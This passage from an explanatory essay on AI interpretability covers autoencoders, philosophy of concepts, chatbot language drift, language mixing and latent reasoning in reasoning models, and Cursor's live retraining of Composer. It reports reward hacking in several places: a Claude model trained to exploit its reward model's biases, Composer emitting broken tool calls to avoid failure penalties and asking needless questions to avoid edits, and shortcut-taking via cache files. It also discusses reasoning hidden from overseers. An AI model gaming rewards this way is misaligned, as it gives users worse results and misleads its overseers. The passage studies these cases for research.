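A and B together have a total strength of 7, while C alone has a strength of 5, so training favours C. If, for example, C is active whenever a text mentions the sea, the researchers have found a feature for the sea without looking for it.

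Each feature still needs a label saying what it responds to. Usually a language model writes the label after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. To test the label, another model uses it to predict which new sentences, or which words in them, will activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the median accuracy across features was 0.75 for sentences and 0.76 for words. The labels often missed examples that activated a feature weakly, since a label based on the strongest examples may describe only part of what the feature responds to.

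Some features may also have no meaning that people would recognise. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an argument by Bereska and Gavves that nothing in the method requires features to have such a meaning, and that they may become harder to interpret as models grow. The definitions researchers use can hide this problem. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, treats a concept as a description in ordinary language. This is practical, but a feature nobody can describe then doesn't count as a concept, so readers can't tell from a list of concepts found this way whether some are indescribable.

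Two runs of the method can also find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explains that, to count shared features, software pairs up the features from two runs and counts a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions is above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 45 degrees).

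*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The others mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, and removing any one of them has little effect. Groups of these non-recurring features also tend to cover the same region in every run, even though the individual features differ. Similarly, two people can describe the same map using different directions, one by how far north and east each place is, and the other by how far north-east and north-west. A feature that looks strange on its own may therefore be an arbitrary way of dividing up something that another run would divide more sensibly.

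Sparse autoencoders never rebuild a model's activations perfectly, and whatever their features miss gets no label. Anthropic researchers found such a gap when they examined a version of Claude that they had trained to exploit the biases of the model that scored its replies. One supposed bias was that the scoring model gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that Claude was exploiting a known weakness in its scoring.

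### Descriptions in plain language

A newer method did find that idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has to reconstruct the activations from this description alone.

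The researchers train both copies together. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that led to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary gradient descent. Nothing in this process rewards a description for being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of ordinary passages, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

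They measure the result by how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructor recovers:

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstructions ÷ error of always guessing the average)

Suppose a single activation is 2 for one word and 6 for another, so the average is 4. Always guessing 4 gives a squared error of 4 for each word, or 8 in total. If the reconstructor gives 3 and 5, the squared errors total 2, and it has explained 1 − 2/8, or 75 per cent, of the variance. For the Claude models in the study, the descriptions explained between 60 and 80 per cent.

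The other 20 to 40 per cent could contain things that the verbaliser has not learned to describe, or that take more than 500 tokens to describe, as well as things that words can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some information may be impossible for a model to verbalise. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even if other tools could find it. That would be a limit of the verbaliser, and people might still understand the trigger easily once another tool had located it.

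### Checking the descriptions

The two copies could achieve a good reconstruction score by developing a code, in which case the descriptions might not mean what they appear to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

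They also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

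The strongest evidence is a case in which the descriptions led the researchers to a discovery they could confirm separately. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found requests that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

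But many of the details in the descriptions are wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that, in the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of the claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of those about people, places and other named things, and 24 per cent of those about finer details. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name the right dynasty but the wrong king. Claims that recur from one word to the next are more reliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes.

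An experiment in the same article makes the reconstruction score look much less useful. The researchers trained two pairs of verbaliser and reconstructor on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first pair started from Claude's normal summaries and the second from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, the first pair explained 70 per cent of the variation and the second 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second pair's claims were false. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word matters most for the reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. Training also reduced the share of true claims in the normal descriptions from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

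A verbaliser might also just guess the input text and describe that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind and found that reconstructing the input text and answering questions from it worked about as well on some common tests. Ruling this out requires a test where the text can't give the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word, with a different word for each model. In parts of the conversation where the text was identical for all the models, the descriptions still named the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, so the word must have come from the activations.

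Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also reveal things a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't put into words directly. But the information was quite ordinary, and another model may be able to express it easily, since Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much better at all three tasks from the text alone.

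Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by rewarding true ones for a short time at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. Training for longer also made the descriptions worse at revealing how a model solved mathematics problems, even as the reconstructions improved. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, similarly reports that training makes descriptions more useful but adds unsupported details. Chen limited the growth in unsupported details on three families of models by having the second model predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

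### Fodor's doubt about learning new concepts

Better tools might locate every concept in a model and still leave some that people could never learn. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a radically new concept, meaning one that the learner can't define using concepts they already have. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out the argument in steps, which in simplified form are:

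1. Suppose a learner can't define a concept, C, in terms of the concepts they have.
2. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
3. To learn C, the learner must therefore confirm a hypothesis about what C means.
4. To confirm a hypothesis, the learner must first be able to think it.
5. The learner can't think this one, because they can't define C.

So the learner can't learn C. Fodor accepted that people don't learn basic concepts such as "doorknob", and must either be born with them or acquire them in some way other than rational learning. If the argument is right, people couldn't be taught a machine concept that nobody could define in human terms.

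Clatterbuck and Gentry reply that learning can change the space in which a learner compares things. Suppose each object has two measurements. The objects at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one group, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to another. No straight line separates the groups, and a simple probe has the same difficulty with two activations of opposite signs. But if the learner adds a third measurement, the product of the other two, its value is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, so a flat surface can separate them. A person chose the product in this example, but a neural network can learn something equivalent through gradient steps, without starting from the hypothesis that products matter. This is a good reason to doubt the second step of Fodor's argument.

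A defender of Fodor could answer that the product was always definable from the two original measurements, so it isn't radically new. Clatterbuck and Gentry concede that there may be no mathematical difference between adding a measurement and using a more complicated rule in the old space, but they argue that the difference still matters for later learning. If one learner merges height and weight into a single measure of "bulk" and another starts with bulk alone, the second can't recover height and weight. It will therefore group new animals differently. That seems right, but it shows that learning changes which concepts come easily. It is less clear that learning produces concepts that can't be defined from the original ones.

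The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems to. A network computes every feature from its input by arithmetic, so every feature can be defined using concepts people understand, but the definition may contain millions of terms. Fodor's argument concerns concepts that have no definition, so it doesn't show that such a feature is unteachable. The limits of human memory and patience are a more plausible obstacle, and overcoming them depends on finding a shorter description, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

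Names may also help people learn concepts. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe a 2007 study in which Lupyan and colleagues taught people to approach one kind of imaginary alien and flee from another that looked very similar. People who also learned the nonsense names "leebish" and "grecious" were faster and more accurate than people who had the same amount of practice without the names. Schut and colleagues never labelled the chess concepts they taught to grandmasters, who might have learned more if each concept had a name.

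### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, argued in a 1974 essay, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, that the idea of a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts makes no sense. Suppose an explorer hears creatures making strange sounds and wonders whether they are speaking. The explorer has to connect the sounds with what the creatures seem to believe, and can do this only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and similar to the explorer's own. If this succeeds, the explorer can translate much of what they say. If it fails completely, the explorer has no reason to think that the sounds express beliefs or concepts at all.

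The argument is about schemes that are unteachable as a whole. It has no bearing on whether a concept is merely unnamed or unlocated, and it allows for individual concepts that are hard to translate, as long as there is enough agreement on other things. Language models meet this condition well, since they learn from human writing and reply in human languages. The researchers could recognise Gemma's odd use of "lack" only because the model used nearly every other word normally.

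A program like AlphaZero is a harder case for Davidson, because it has no language to translate. If one network could learn an idea from another and play better as a result, while the best human players repeatedly failed to learn it, that would be some evidence of a concept people can't share. Davidson might answer that the networks had passed on a skill rather than a concept. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "concept", which some philosophers hesitate to apply to networks. Boge and de Regt use it for convenience in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, though Boge has argued elsewhere that networks may only imitate acquiring concepts.

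Boge and de Regt nevertheless think that networks might make scientific progress with features that people find very hard to grasp. They compare such features to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Nobody would naturally sort objects this way, but people can learn the definition in a minute. A useful feature could be just as unnatural and take far longer to define.

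Their example from physics shows how easily researchers could fail to locate such a feature. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new kind of particle. Physicists normally do this by calculating the particle's mass from the energy and motion of the fragments. The network received only the basic measurements, but when the researchers adjusted the data so that mass no longer distinguished these collisions, it could no longer pick them out. It had apparently been calculating the mass from those measurements. The researchers could run this test because they already knew about mass. If the network had relied on a quantity that no physicist had thought of, they would not have known what to remove from the data.

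## Reports of machines inventing private languages

The physicists' network calculated mass internally, but some networks exchange messages, which people can follow only if they know the language. In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that two Facebook chatbots had invented their own language and that alarmed engineers had shut them down. The chatbots' English had broken down, but the researchers knew why and had described the remedy weeks before the newspaper reports.

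### How the chatbots' English broke down

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents (programs that act towards a goal) bargain over a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the objects, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each. The values made it impossible for both to score 10, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree.

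The researchers first paid people to bargain with each other online and collected 5,808 conversations. They trained a network to predict each next word in the conversations, much as a company pretrains a language model. The network learned fluent English but gave in too easily. It averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8.

They then used reinforcement learning. The agent held practice negotiations, and every word it had produced earned credit from the final deal:

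credit = 0.95ⁿ × (score − average score)

where n is the number of words from that word to the end of the conversation. Suppose the average score is 6 and the agent gets a deal worth 8. Its last word earns a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier earns about 1.2. Training makes words with positive credit more probable. Nothing in the formula measures whether they form an English sentence, so if the agent happened to repeat "to me" on its way to a good deal, the repetition would become more probable too.

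The researchers reported that updating both agents' weights in this way "led to divergence from human language". In the best-known exchange, one agent wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words, and the other answered "you i everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". He compared the result to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an object.

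That is a plausible reading of the repeated "to me", but it is only an illustration. To test it, someone would have to change the number of repetitions and see whether the other agent accepted a different share. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017) reports that some of these negotiations ended in a deal, so the messages may have carried information. But the agents could have reached some deals while ignoring most of the words.

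Lewis and colleagues updated only one agent and kept the original network, which had learned from human conversations, as its fixed partner. An agent that drifted too far therefore risked being misunderstood and losing the deal. After every four reinforcement updates, they also trained the agent once on the human conversations. With these changes, it averaged 7.1 points against the original network's 4.2, and nearly all its new sentences were fluent English.

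A little drift may have remained. The researchers measured how well each network predicted what people had written, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, though the researchers point out that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

### How a training problem became a shutdown

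Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017, explaining that the researchers had trained the system on humanlike language "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". A month later, the magazine Fast Co. Design published the odd exchange in an article that the fact-checking site Snopes describes as free of scaremongering. The next day, Elon Musk told American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation.

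The alarming versions appeared about two weeks later. The Independent reported in its headline that the robots had shut down "after they start talking to each other in their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". Some outlets copied one another. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) traced most of the Indian coverage to a news agency that had relied on Tech Times, which had relied on an Inquisitr story.

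Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers wanted chatbots that could talk to people, so they had stopped the experiments in which the English broke down and continued with different settings. Lewis said that by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a computer. The Independent later amended its article to say that the programs had not been doing the work required.

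Facebook's own announcement said that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", and Lewis also called it a language, though a simple one. Reporters did not make up that idea, but they added the fear and the suggestion that the engineers had lost control.

### Why wording drifts

Suppose two negotiating agents both gradually swap the meanings of "hat" and "ball". Every negotiation still ends with the same deal and the same reward, so training on the reward alone will not swap the meanings back. A person reading the messages would see perfect English but misunderstand every sentence that mentions a hat. Wording can drift in this way wherever the drift doesn't lower the reward. Drift differs from reward hacking in that it need not raise the reward.

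*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied this with a translation game. One agent might translate a French sentence into English and another translate the English into German, with a reward only for good German. When the agents were trained on this reward alone, their English became repetitive, as it did at Facebook. The researchers then added a reward for text to which a separate language model assigned high probability. This made the grammar more natural, but the English still did not reliably mean the same as the original sentence. The added reward could not detect when words such as "hat" and "ball" were swapped, so the researchers also added a constraint on meaning.

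In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues tried another remedy. They copied an agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then had the original learn by imitating the copy's messages. Repeating this reduced the drift and improved the agents' performance in a simple signalling game and a translation game, so keeping language readable does not always make agents worse at their task.

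### Codes that start from nothing

Facebook's agents began with English, whereas agents in research on emergent communication begin with meaningless symbols and have to develop a code to complete a shared task. The linguist Mark Liberman, quoted in the Independent, doubted that the Facebook process produced words, phrases and sentences like those in human languages. Researchers have tested emergent codes for such structure.

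Researchers have mostly looked for compositionality, which means building complex messages from simpler parts. Suppose an agent calls a red circle "3 7", a red square "3 2", a blue circle "5 7" and a blue square "5 2". The first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so someone who knew three of the messages could work out the fourth.

A common measure, topographic similarity, is the correlation between how much objects differ and how much their messages differ. Here, two objects that differ in one property have messages that differ in one symbol, and two that differ in both properties have messages that differ in both symbols, so the correlation is 1. If the two red objects swap messages, it drops to −0.5. The agents can still tell all four objects apart and earn the same reward, but anyone learning the code now has to memorise it.

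*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) notes that emergent codes are often neither compositional nor efficient, and that agents can use them even when the input is random noise. This suggests that the messages do not always describe what a person would notice. Researchers disagree about whether compositional codes help agents deal with new situations.

People can at least partly translate some of these codes. In *Speaking Your Language* (2024), agents had to refer to positions in a sequence, and the researchers compiled a dictionary of their messages by measuring how often symbols and meanings occurred together. If a symbol appears in 10 per cent of messages and a meaning in 10 per cent of situations, they would occur together 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they occur together 8 per cent of the time, the symbol is probably related to that meaning.

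The dictionary showed a simple word order. The symbol 7 always came first in a message, and the pair 0, 2 always came second. For rare positions, such as the one just after the beginning, the agents used a message that did not break down into parts. The researchers suggest that building these messages from parts would bring no benefit, because each rare position made up only 1 to 2 per cent of the data. Human languages also have set phrases that learners have to memorise whole.

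Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that such codes are "very simple and never language-like" because the tasks are so limited. A code for dividing up hats only has to cover a few meanings, most of them easy to say in English.

### Odd wording in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When reinforcement learning rewards them only for a correct final answer, the conditions for drift are similar to those at Facebook, except that each model writes for itself.

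*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment on a model with 7 billion weights, whose reasoning increasingly mixed languages as training went on. When the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, the mixing stayed under control. The model did about as well as before in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models switched between Chinese and English on mathematics problems written in Chinese. Formulas did not count as English.

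| Model | Kind of training | Answers that mixed languages | Average switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human ratings | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement on checked answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement on checked answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement, no language reward | 10.9% | 0.21 |
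| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement with language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Fine-tuning and training on human ratings reduced language mixing, probably because people prefer replies in one language. Reinforcement learning on checked answers increased it. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no reward for consistent language, mixed languages less than DeepSeek-R1, which had one. This contradicts DeepSeek's own account. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they always selected the most probable token.

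Mixing also depended heavily on the language of the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in only 0.6 per cent of its answers to problems in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a similar pattern in other languages, with reasoning reverting during reinforcement learning to the language that had dominated pretraining. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the mix of languages in the text mirrors the mix in the models' internal representations. These models therefore seem to be drifting towards the human language they handle best rather than towards a new one.

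In February 2026, OpenAI published more recent figures with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. They came from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In Apollo's tests, 0.55 per cent of the tokens in the model's reasoning, or about one in 180, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for the earlier GPT-5. These counts would not include a switch into French or Spanish, which use the Latin alphabet. OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that some unusual terms in the reasoning of o3, another of its models, had changed meaning during training and were hard to spot without extensive manual review.

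### Whether the odd words mean anything

An out-of-place word in a chain of thought may be useful shorthand or noise. William Merrill, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, which suggests that many were ordinary substitutions. But they were also more common when the model's reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, so some may have been a result of the model malfunctioning.

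Li and colleagues blocked language mixing to test whether it helps. At each step, they removed all English words from the choices available to QwQ-32B-Preview, so it had to reason in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems but improved on another set of problems, from the Chinese university entrance exam. They also trained a probe to predict when switching languages would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

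The 5.6-point fall may overstate the value of mixing, because the restriction also forces the model to continue from sentences it would not normally write. Still, the opposite results on the two sets of problems are hard to explain if the language makes no difference. Li and colleagues also found that, in checkpoints from another model's training, mixed-language attempts tended to score higher than the others, so training reinforced the drift toward mixing.

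A bilingual reader could follow most of the published examples. In one, the model wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest that a definition is still to come. Each takes two tokens, while the English word takes one. Bilingual people switch languages for similar reasons. The example is also less strange than Gemma's use of "lack" for a short answer, because "undefined" has its normal meaning.

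### Reasoning in activations

A language model normally turns its activations into a word at each step and carries only that word forward. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model skip the word and carry the activations forward instead. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

Suppose a model solving a maze reaches a fork. Its last layer contains just two activations, 0.9 in favour of going left and 0.8 in favour of going right. If it has to write a word, it writes "left", and the next step receives the list of numbers for that word, (1, 0), which no longer shows that "right" was almost as good. With Coconut, the next step receives (0.9, 0.8) instead. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a "thought" can in principle keep several possible next steps open at once.

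In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), slightly simplified, the loop is

h = F(question, earlier thoughts)

next thought = g(h)

where F is the language model, h is the list of activations it produces at the last position, and g either leaves that list unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of rounds, the model goes back to producing words and writes its answer. To train a model to work this way, Coconut starts with examples of written reasoning and replaces the written steps with thoughts in stages. A later method, CODI, trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into thoughts.

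The main attraction is speed. *CoLT* (2026), which applies the idea to models that handle images as well as text, divides the written reasoning into equal shares, one for each thought. If the reasoning would take 60 tokens and the model uses six thoughts, each replaces ten tokens, and the model runs six times instead of 60 before it starts its answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the efficiency and the safety concerns to the fact that the thoughts never become text.

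It is less clear how much the thoughts contribute to the answer. Many researchers treat them as a scratchpad that the model consults, but *The Weight of Silence* argues from chess experiments that the weights matter more. If so, training with latent thoughts may improve a model largely by changing its weights, and someone who decoded every thought could still miss what determined the move.

### How much of it people can decode

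The simplest way to read a latent thought is to find the words the model would most likely produce from it. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), this recovers only fragments of the reasoning in earlier methods. Searching through many candidate explanations can recover a whole chain of steps, but it does not show that the model's answer depended on them.

The model built for that paper has a separate decoder that turns the model's internal reasoning into written steps. The researchers checked those steps for the intermediate results needed to solve each problem. For example, if a shop has three boxes of four pencils and sells five pencils, the number 12 should appear before the answer, 7. Every intermediate result appeared in the right order on about half of the questions, more than for any earlier method they tested.

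They also used pairs of problems that differed in one intermediate value. If the boxes hold six pencils instead of four, the decoded steps should contain 18, and the answer should change to 13. The decoded steps usually contained the new value, and the answers were consistent with those steps far more often than with earlier methods. This is better evidence than a plausible translation because it connects the decoded steps to the answer. On the other half of the questions, the decoder may have been too weak, or the model may have skipped a step or solved the problem differently from the reference solution.

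Researchers disagree about how to interpret latent thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found directions in them that appeared to correspond to reasoning steps. Changing the thoughts along these directions improved the model's performance without changing its weights, so the thoughts had some effect on the answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* warns against treating a visible pattern as an explanation of how the model works. Both positions can be right, since changing a thought may affect the answer even if researchers have misunderstood what the thought represents.

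As of May 2026, there was no sign that a leading released model used latent reasoning, though companies do not publish every detail of their models' designs. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists text-based reasoning among the properties of today's systems and discusses latent reasoning as a possible future development. The institute interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace text-based reasoning.

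### What a model cannot say and what it does not say

Even models that reason in text do much of their computation in activations, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that written reasoning can differ from the internal computation behind an answer. If something is missing from the text, the model may be unable to put it into words, or it may be able to but not do so.

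Further training can help show whether a model's silence or odd wording reflects a fixed limit. If the model starts to express something clearly once training rewards clear wording, the limit was not fixed. Facebook's agents could bargain in English once their training required it, and DeepSeek's model could reason in one language with slightly worse results in programming. Both systems could express what they needed to without the strange text.

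A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, because the training might have been too short. Latent thoughts make the two cases even harder to tell apart, because a model that uses them produces no text at those steps, whether or not it could.

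## A coding model retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used reinforcement learning on a model that people were already working with. The model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Few released products come closer to learning from use. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion and renamed the editor Grok Build (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026).

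### One five-hour cycle

Companies usually train coding models in simulations, where the model works on a copy of a project and software checks the result. These simulations can reproduce a computer very realistically, but users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor uses real users for part of the training.

Each cycle begins with a checkpoint that is already in use. The editor records how people respond to it, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which training uses to update all the model's weights. The company then tests the new checkpoint on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle collects reactions to that one.

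If a user asks for a function that sorts invoices by date and keeps the code Composer writes, that would earn a positive reward, and training would make similar code slightly more probable. If another user deletes the code and complains that it broke something, training would make it less probable. But a single reaction is weak evidence, since people also delete good code when their plans change, so the method needs a lot of data. If users keep 52 per cent of edits in one style and 50 per cent in another, a sample of 100 edits of each would put the worse style ahead more than a third of the time. With 100,000 of each, this would almost never happen.

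The cycle also has to be fast, so that nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained. Reactions to an old version may concern behavior that the current one no longer shows. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller feature that suggests code as people type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a cycle for Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Broken tool calls and too many questions

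Like self-play, training on live reactions is prone to reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for simple code might split its work into absurdly small functions because small functions score as simple. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose while they trained Composer on live reactions.

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending instructions called tool calls. In one case, the company's software originally left examples with invalid calls out of training. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

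Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20 per cent of the time. A proper attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, other replies become more probable, including broken calls, which are never penalised. On an easy task with a 90 per cent success rate, a proper attempt scores 0.8 on average, so training makes proper attempts more probable. The model would therefore learn to break its calls mainly on hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this "deliberately", but training could produce this behaviour without any plan or intention.

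They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, it scores worse than a proper attempt, which scores −0.6. They do not say how they noticed the problem.

The other case was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often good behaviour, such as when a user writes "make it faster" and could mean either the website or the tests. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it lost no reward for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. Staff caught this by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and changed the formula to keep the rate stable. The company has not published either version of the formula.

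Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live reactions makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain. But complaints make cheating harder to get away with only if they affect the reward. When a task ended in a broken call, the user got a bad result, but the software discarded the example. Other users got a needless question instead of code, and the reward formula largely failed to account for that too. In the case where the company says how it noticed the problem, it did so through its own monitoring.

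Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations as well. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature that software had removed from a working program. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted function had been declared. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an outside library. Staff found these shortcuts using AI monitoring agents.

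### What the company's figures show

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. With the retrained version, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delay fell by 10.3 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that retraining on reactions changed how Composer behaved with real users in the direction the company wanted.

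It is hard to tell how large the improvement was. The company does not give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error, and does not say whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. If 10 in every 100 follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would leave about 9.7, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave about 6.9.

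The measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they can improve without the code getting better. People keep code with bugs they haven't noticed, and a user who gives up may not send a complaint. The share of edits that users keep would rise if Composer avoided difficult edits, as it did by asking too many questions. In a stronger test, programmers would check the code for errors some weeks later, without knowing which version wrote it.

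After training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Together, these figures mean that users got about as much useful code as before, with fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if Tab had previously made 100 suggestions and users had accepted 25, it would now make 79, and users would accept about 25 of them, or 32 per cent. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

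GitHub, which makes the rival product Copilot, had trouble with the same measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that it originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company added other measures, such as how many of the accepted characters people kept.

### Which decisions people made

Most of Composer's ability came from earlier training, and the five-hour cycle of training on users' reactions adjusts a model that could already program. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, and Cursor trained it further on a large collection of code and then by reinforcement learning in simulations. Sequoia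 Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* also describes Composer as the product of further training on an open-source base.

People also made decisions at every step of the cycle.

| Step | What people decided |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Which model to build on, and how to train it before release |
| Use | Which users get the checkpoint, and which tools it can call |
| Collection | Which user actions to record, and which examples to leave out |
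| Rewards | Which reactions count as good or bad, and by how much |
| Update | The training method, the amount of data per step, and how far the weights move |
| Testing | Which tests to run, and how large a drop is acceptable |
| Release | When to replace the old checkpoint |
| Monitoring | Which behaviour to track, and when to change the rewards |

Software probably carries out most of these steps without anyone approving each one, but people set the rules it follows. Of the four meanings of "self-learning", Composer fits the one in which a company retrains a model on how people use it. A user's correction does not affect the model's weights until the company releases a later checkpoint.

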